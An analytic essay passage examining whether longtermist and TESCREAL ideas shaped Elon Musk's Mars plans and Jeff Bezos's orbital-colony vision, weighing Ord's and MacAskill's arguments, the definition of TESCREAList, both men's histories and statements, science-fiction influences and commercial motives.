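Even if Musk did become a sincere longtermist, he might have been wiser to spend his money on something other than Mars. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, considers the case for settling other worlds in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that Tabas quotes, Ord reasons that humanity would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely if it lived in a growing number of places and disasters struck each of them independently. Tabas dislikes the conclusion but accepts that this kind of argument is statistically valid.

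How much protection a second planet offers depends on whether the disasters are independent. If Earth and Mars each had a 10 per cent chance of destruction in a given century, and the dangers were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if nine of those ten percentage points came from something that would strike both planets, the chance of losing both would still be about 9 per cent, and settling the second planet would have reduced the risk very little.

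Ord himself says that war and disease could spread between planets and that a hostile AGI would probably reach them all, so settling space would help but would be far from sufficient. He roughly estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in ten thousand from all natural causes together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. A Mars settlement would therefore protect best against the smallest of these risks. It could also help in a pandemic, because infected travellers would probably fall ill during the six-month voyage.

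Shelters on Earth could provide some of the same protection. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, who study global catastrophes, proposed in 2015 that a good refuge should be self-sufficient and cut off from the Earth's surface. They considered sites underground, underwater and in space. Beckstead, also in 2015, doubted that even purpose-built shelters on Earth would add much, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in existing bunkers would survive many disasters anyway. A shelter can also protect people as soon as it has supplies, while a Martian city would protect humanity only once it could survive without Earth. Musk thinks building the city alone would take more than twenty years. Someone who shared all of Ord's values and expected AGI within a decade would have little reason to choose Mars.

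Tabas reads MacAskill differently, as a leading advocate of expansion into space. MacAskill does write of a "moral case for space settlement", arguing that a civilisation spread over many solar systems could last for trillions of years, and that making this happen would be enormously important if that society were flourishing. But this passage is about other stars, and in it he does not compare a city on Mars with a shelter on Earth. Tabas also quotes MacAskill's remark that people now have "an outsized opportunity to make a difference", and glosses it as an outsized moral imperative to expand into the solar system. The quoted words don't mention space, so the urgency is Tabas's inference. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever first seizes resources in space could gain a lasting advantage. They want international rules in place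 beforehand, which hardly encourages a private company to hurry.

Tabas's main objection is moral. He accuses the New Futurists of embracing what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. Under total utilitarianism, ten trillion people with a well-being of 1 each do count for more than ten billion with a well-being of 100 each, and MacAskill thinks the conclusion is less repugnant than it first appears. But Tabas goes too far when he writes that the case for space would hold even if everyone there lived the worst life imaginable. Lives that bad would have negative well-being, so adding them would lower the total, and a total utilitarian who expected such lives on Mars would have a strong reason to oppose settling it.

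A defender of Torres could reasonably answer that Ord and MacAskill disagree with Musk about timing and cost, but all three want humanity to reach the stars eventually. People also misapply doctrines they sincerely hold, so Musk could be acting on longtermism even if most longtermists would spend the money differently. Longtermists' doubts about Mars weaken the claim that longtermism justifies his plan much more than the claim that it influenced him.

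### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Any claim about influence also needs a clear test of who holds the ideology. One definition in Torres's 2023 essay requires belief in most or all of the seven ideologies, and the other requires links with more than one of the movements. The joint paper is looser still and applies the label to people who subscribe to, or appear to endorse, any or all of the seven.

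If belonging to one of the movements is enough to make someone a TESCREAList, the label covers both Hughes and a person who gives a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets because the evidence for them is good. It could also cover someone who rejects transhumanism, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle, since Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the later movements in the acronym need not be transhumanist.

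The test is also circular when applied to space. If wanting to settle space, which Brennan counts as Extropian, is enough to make Musk and Bezos TESCREALists, then TESCREALism cannot explain why they want to settle it, because that desire is the only evidence that they are TESCREALists. Wanting to leave Earth eventually cannot be enough either. Brennan's essay in Asterisk quotes Torres's observation that people will need advanced technology if they want to escape before the Sun sterilises the planet in about a billion years. Torres also supports long-term thinking and concern for future generations, so neither can identify someone as a TESCREAList.

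A person's denial that they hold TESCREAL views would not count for much against the label. Torres told Sirius that many people in Silicon Valley would not call themselves transhumanists or longtermists, but that their worldview still "looks a lot like longtermism". This reasoning is legitimate up to a point, since people often hold ideologies they have no name for, as Brennan's Republicans and Democrats do. But if neither a denial nor disagreement with most of the seven movements can count against the label, little can count against it.

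The stricter test, which requires belief in most or all of the bundle, is more useful because a person could fail it. The sources disagree even about whether Musk meets it. Globaia lists him as a leading figure only under longtermism, while Jaiswal reports that the paper places him in several categories. Evidence against calling either Musk or Bezos a TESCREAList would include a lasting preference for human bodies and minds as they are, a refusal to trade the interests of living people for those of possible future people, or a wish to settle space that he held for other reasons before he encountered any of the movements.

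## What Musk's and Bezos's own words and histories show

Musk and Bezos both wanted people to live in space well before philosophers coined the word "longtermism" in about 2017. Either man could still have adopted an older TESCREAL ideology, such as Extropianism, or found new reasons for a plan he already had.

### How Musk came to Mars

In 2001 Musk gave $5,000 to the Mars Society, according to a profile in the Deccan Herald. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin had started the society to campaign for sending people to Mars, and explained how to do it in his book *The Case for Mars* (1996). Musk founded SpaceX the following year. By his own account, he had first wanted only to land a small greenhouse on Mars, hoping that pictures of plants growing there would excite the public and win NASA a bigger budget. He tried to buy Russian missiles to launch it, found them too expensive, and decided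 to build rockets himself.

Zubrin may also have influenced SpaceX's engineering. He proposed sending an empty return ship ahead of the crew, with a supply of hydrogen. The hydrogen would react with carbon dioxide from the Martian air to make methane and water, and splitting the water would provide oxygen to burn the methane. The crew would then not have to carry fuel for the journey home. Starship burns methane and oxygen, and SpaceX plans to refuel it on Mars in much the same way, using hydrogen from Martian ice. But methane has other advantages, and Blue Origin uses it too, so the choice of fuel only modestly supports a link that the donation already makes likely.

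In an essay on the kinds of civilisation that might spread into space, Nielsen puts Musk and Zubrin in a "minimal" tradition of space development, and Bezos, O'Neill and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun in a "maximal" one. This distinction explains why Musk wants a planet and Bezos wants orbital colonies, which a shared TESCREAL ideology does not explain.

Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" came out in 2002, the year Musk founded SpaceX, and nobody has established whether Musk read it. Musk had already given money to the Mars Society by then. The earliest link between Musk and Bostrom that Torres mentions in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) is Musk's tweet recommending *Superintelligence* soon after it was published in 2014.

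Still, Zubrin's influence doesn't explain the whole plan. He told the Deccan Herald that Musk's scheme for colonising Mars is "nuts", and he wants Americans to go there for the challenge and the science. Musk mainly argues that a second home would insure humanity against disaster. He could have taken that argument from longtermism later, or become more confident in it because of longtermism.

### What Musk endorsed and paid for

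On 2 August 2022, about two weeks before *What We Owe the Future* went on sale in the United States, Musk (2022) shared MacAskill's tweet announcing the book and added, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." MacAskill's tweet called improving the long-run future "a key moral priority", so Musk publicly agreed with the weaker form of longtermism. But the word "match" suggests that he already had a philosophy and recognised it in MacAskill's. Taken literally, Musk's tweet is strong evidence that their views are similar, but almost no evidence that MacAskill influenced him.

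Musk's other well-known endorsement is weaker than it often appears. In May 2022 he shared a link to "Astronomical Waste" with the words "Likely the most important paper ever written". The Deccan Herald's report could make the phrase sound like Musk's own, but Torres, writing in Salon two months later, attributes it to the tweet Musk shared. Torres grants that people don't always endorse what they retweet, but thinks Musk did here. That is reasonable, since Musk rarely shares philosophy papers. It is less clear whether he absorbed the paper's argument. Bostrom puts safety before speed, whereas Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2025 that settling Mars was "a race against time".

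Torres's fullest argument about Musk, made in an essay for Salon, is an inference to the best explanation. Musk wants to colonise space quickly, enhance human intelligence with brain implants, raise birth rates and prevent a disaster caused by superintelligent machines. Bostrom has written in favour of enhancement and about each of these dangers, so Torres concludes that Musk's decisions "make the most sense" if he is a longtermist of Bostrom's kind. Torres also lists Bostrom's priorities in order, with reducing existential risk in the first four places and colonising space fifth.

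But other theories explain the same facts. Torres connects Musk's worry about birth rates with Bostrom's remark that less intelligent people might outbreed others, while noting that Musk has not used such language. Ranger and Ranger (2025), in *Muskian Futurism*, a study of the ideas surrounding Musk's public persona, connect the same worry with white nationalism and the "great replacement" conspiracy theory. Musk himself has given a simpler reason, that a shrinking population on Earth would leave too few people for Mars.

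Musk's remarks about consciousness are better evidence, because they include digital minds, an idea peculiar to the movements. In a 2022 TED interview, which Torres quotes, he said his driving philosophy was to "expand the scope and scale of consciousness", and he specified "biological and digital". Someone who only wanted a backup for humanity would not need digital minds. Neuralink, his brain-implant company, also aims eventually to join human brains to AI so that people can keep up with machines. On these two points, Musk is a transhumanist by most definitions.

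Musk's reason for wanting more consciousness differs from Bostrom's, though. He told TED that more minds would be better able to work out which questions to ask about the universe, whereas a total utilitarian wants more minds because each can have a good life. Musk's reason is close to the joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer finds the answer to everything but nobody knows the question. He has often credited the novel with shaping his outlook.

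Musk has also paid for research by people in the bundle. In 2015, a few months after recommending Bostrom's book on superintelligence, he gave about $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology. The institute used some of the money to help fund Bostrom's centre at Oxford. The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, told the Deccan Herald that he and Musk had bonded over their expectations of AI. Musk co-founded OpenAI later in 2015. Here the order of events does fit influence, because Musk praised an argument before spending money in line with it. But this was influence on his work in AI, which is the subject of Gebru and Torres's joint paper, and SpaceX was already 13 years old.

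Bostrom does not claim to have influenced Musk. He wrote to the Deccan Herald that Musk seemed to follow no particular school and was "inclined to do his own thinking". His statement is not decisive, because he might prefer not to be associated with Musk, but it is consistent with the dates.

### How Musk uses existential risk

Musk uses the longtermists' vocabulary in private as well as in public. In 2017 he emailed a company lawyer about a Tesla pay package that could bring him $55.8 billion. He said he wanted the money for "minimizing existential risk by putting the money toward Mars", and added that this was "kinda crazy" but true. The email became public only through a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders. Because he wasn't writing for the public, the email is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. It is also the clearest case of what Torres means by justification, because Musk was using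 the fate of humanity as a reason to be paid more.

The argument appears again in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus from 3 June. SpaceX warns of asteroids, volcanoes, changes in the Sun and global wars, and says it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. It also claims that relying on one planet carries "existential risk with a probability of one". This is true over unlimited time, since the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but that is hundreds of millions of years away and gives no reason to hurry. If the risk of extinction from natural causes is one in ten thousand per century, as Ord estimates, humanity could expect to survive such dangers for about a million years. A longtermist deciding what to do now would ask which of this century's risks money could reduce most cheaply.

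Musk seldom makes such comparisons. He has used the language of existential danger for superintelligent AI and for "the woke mind virus" in AI systems, and he has called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. In 2025 he told a crowd that an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court might affect "the entire destiny of humanity". The Deccan Herald calls this a tautology in which anything Musk is fighting must be existential. Longtermists use existential risk to rank problems, which doesn't work if nearly every cause qualifies.

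Some of Musk's phrases do come from people involved in the TESCREAL movements. Scientific American's *Why Elon Musk’s ‘Fork in the Road’ Is Really a Dead End* recounts that in December 2024 he captioned a photograph of a giant fork sculpture with a remark about getting civilisation past the "Fermi Great Filters". The physicist Enrico Fermi had wondered why humans see no sign of aliens. Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the Extropians' discussions in the 1990s, suggested that some step on the way to a spacefaring civilisation must be so hard that almost no species gets through it, and called this the Great Filter. The article objects that such survivalist thinking can justify technological escalation whatever the consequences.

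Musk's part in cutting American foreign aid in 2025 only partly supports Torres's argument that longtermism excuses the rich for neglecting the poor. Musk boasted of feeding the US aid agency, USAID, "into the wood chipper", but he cited waste and what he called "civilizational suicidal empathy" as his reasons, not the interests of people in the far future. His claim to be defending civilisation does resemble longtermist reasoning. But MacAskill, a leading longtermist, opposed the cuts, telling the Deccan Herald that protecting the future requires international cooperation and not "dismantling the very institutions" that make it possible.

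### Bezos since 1982

According to WLRN's *Jeff Bezos* (2013), Bezos described his plan to the Miami Herald in June 1982, when he left Miami Palmetto Senior High as the top student in his year. He hoped to put hotels, yachts, amusement parks and colonies for two or three million people into orbit. "The whole idea is to preserve the earth," he said. Under his plan, everyone would eventually leave, and the planet would become a kind of park.

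Bezos was 18 at the time, and the Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared six years later. He went on to Princeton, where O'Neill taught physics, and led the campus branch of a student society for space exploration. He already had the idea of orbital colonies by then, so it cannot have come from O'Neill's teaching there, but it could have come from O'Neill's book on the subject, *The High Frontier*, which had been in print for five years when Bezos was 18. His reference to preserving Earth also echoes O'Neill, who hoped that moving industry into space would relieve pressure on the planet.

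The plan changed little afterwards. Fortune (2016) reported that Bezos proposed at a conference that year that Earth be "rezoned" for homes and light commercial use, with giant chip factories in space sending their products down. People would now stay on Earth while the factories moved to space. He added that humans would settle Mars too, and should, "because it's cool". That year he also rejected Musk's central argument for going into space, which is to have a backup planet.

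A critic could cite two of Bezos's other interests as links to the movements. He has spent tens of millions of dollars on a clock inside a Texas mountain that should run for 10,000 years and is meant to encourage long-term thinking. His investment company also put money into Unity Biotechnology, which was developing drugs for diseases of ageing. Both are weak evidence, because Torres also supports long-term thinking, and many investors who have no wish to become posthuman would like to profit from treating arthritis. To show that the movements influenced Bezos's space plan, a critic would need evidence that something Bezos encountered after 1982 changed it.

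### Bezos's argument from energy

In a May 2019 talk in Washington, Bezos showed pictures of O'Neill colonies and explained why he thought people would need them. His main argument was about energy. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years and is about 370 times as large after 200 years.

The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy on average, so in 200 years it would need about 7,400. A solar panel that converts a fifth of the sunlight it receives produces about 37 watts per square metre, averaged over nights, seasons and cloudy weather. Supplying 7,400 terawatts would therefore take 200 million square kilometres of panels, and Earth has only about 150 million square kilometres of land. About thirty years later, the panels would have to cover the oceans as well. Bezos concluded that humanity would have to accept rationing if it stayed on Earth, but could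 keep growing if it used the resources of the solar system.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the growth rate. World energy use has grown by closer to 1.5 per cent a year over the past decade or so. At that rate it would rise about twentyfold in 200 years, and solar panels covering an area slightly larger than the United States could meet the demand. Becker also objects that expanding into space would not end the problem, because at 3 per cent a year humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years.

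Bezos's argument depends on the belief that people should always be able to use more energy than they do now, not on existential risk, AGI or digital minds. That belief can certainly serve as a justification, since Bezos, as Amazon's founder, has an obvious interest in a future where nobody needs to consume less. But the justification appeals to growth and conservation, and many politicians and economists who have never heard of the Extropians would accept at least the appeal to growth.

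Bezos came closest to longtermism when he said in the same talk that a trillion people would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. The remark is compatible with total utilitarianism, which would also count the other people's happiness. But it doesn't require that view, since someone could want more geniuses because their work would benefit everyone.

SpaceX now makes a similar argument. It expects that Earth will not be able to sustain the computing that advanced AI needs, and it calls the Sun "the only truly scalable solution". Musk's company therefore wants to move an energy-intensive industry into orbit partly to spare Earth's resources, as Bezos proposed doing with chip factories ten years earlier.

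### Science fiction, the frontier and money

Both men have often talked about the science fiction they love. Musk said in a 2024 talk that he wanted to "make science fiction not fiction forever" (Fortune, 2024). He has also said that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels taught him to prolong civilisation and shorten any dark age. In the stories, which Asimov began publishing in 1942, scholars settle a remote planet to preserve knowledge while a galactic empire collapses. Their plan closely resembles the argument for settling Mars as a backup for civilisation.

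Fiction could account for even the parts of Musk's outlook that look most like TESCREAL. The Chinese columnist NASA爱好者 (2026) points out in *SpaceX的终极赌注* that SpaceX lands its boosters on three uncrewed ships named after starships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Musk said in 2023 that these novels were the best portrayal of a future with AI. Banks imagined people who alter their bodies at will, live in huge artificial habitats and leave most of the work to superintelligent machines. He published the first Culture novel in 1987, a year before the first issue of *Extropy*. Banks was a socialist, and his characters have no use for money, so Musk must have been selective in what he took from the novels.

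Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, argues in *Astrotopia* (2022) that the corporate space race revives the Christian ideas Europeans used to justify conquest, above all the idea that God had given them a new world to use, and its American version, Manifest Destiny. Zubrin links the frontier myth directly to Musk, having argued that Americans need Mars to replace the western frontier that once kept their society inventive. SpaceX likewise describes space as the "largest economic frontier in human history". But Americans have talked about space this way since the 1960s, so Rubenstein's account explains the plans' wide appeal better than it explains why these two men spent their fortunes on them.

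Ranger and Ranger doubt that Musk's stated ideals matter much. They describe "Muskian futurism", a term they take from the video essayist Tom Nicholas, as a mixture of futurism, internet libertarianism, anti-democratic "neo-reaction", white supremacism and self-interest. They call self-interest its "north star" and write that Musk does not want to colonise Mars but "to colonise NASA". Some facts are consistent with this view. The US government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Semafor, and Musk was working for the Trump administration when the company won $5.9 billion in government contracts in 2025.

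The accounts in SpaceX's prospectus also fit a commercial explanation. In 2025 its Starlink business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the company spent $3 billion developing Starship. Starship could take people to Mars, but SpaceX also needs it to launch satellites. Capital spending on AI that year was $12.7 billion, more than three times that of the space segment. Musk's pay fits both an ideological and a commercial explanation, since one award of shares depends on the Martian colony and another, as NASA爱好者 explains, depends on data centres in space that draw at least 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's current power use.

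Self-interest is a much less convincing explanation for the founding of SpaceX. In 2002 Musk put about $100 million of his own money into an industry where private companies had nearly always failed, and he has said he gave SpaceX a one in ten chance of success. Someone who only wanted to get richer had many safer choices. Bezos also sold Amazon shares for years to fund Blue Origin, which earned very little in that time.
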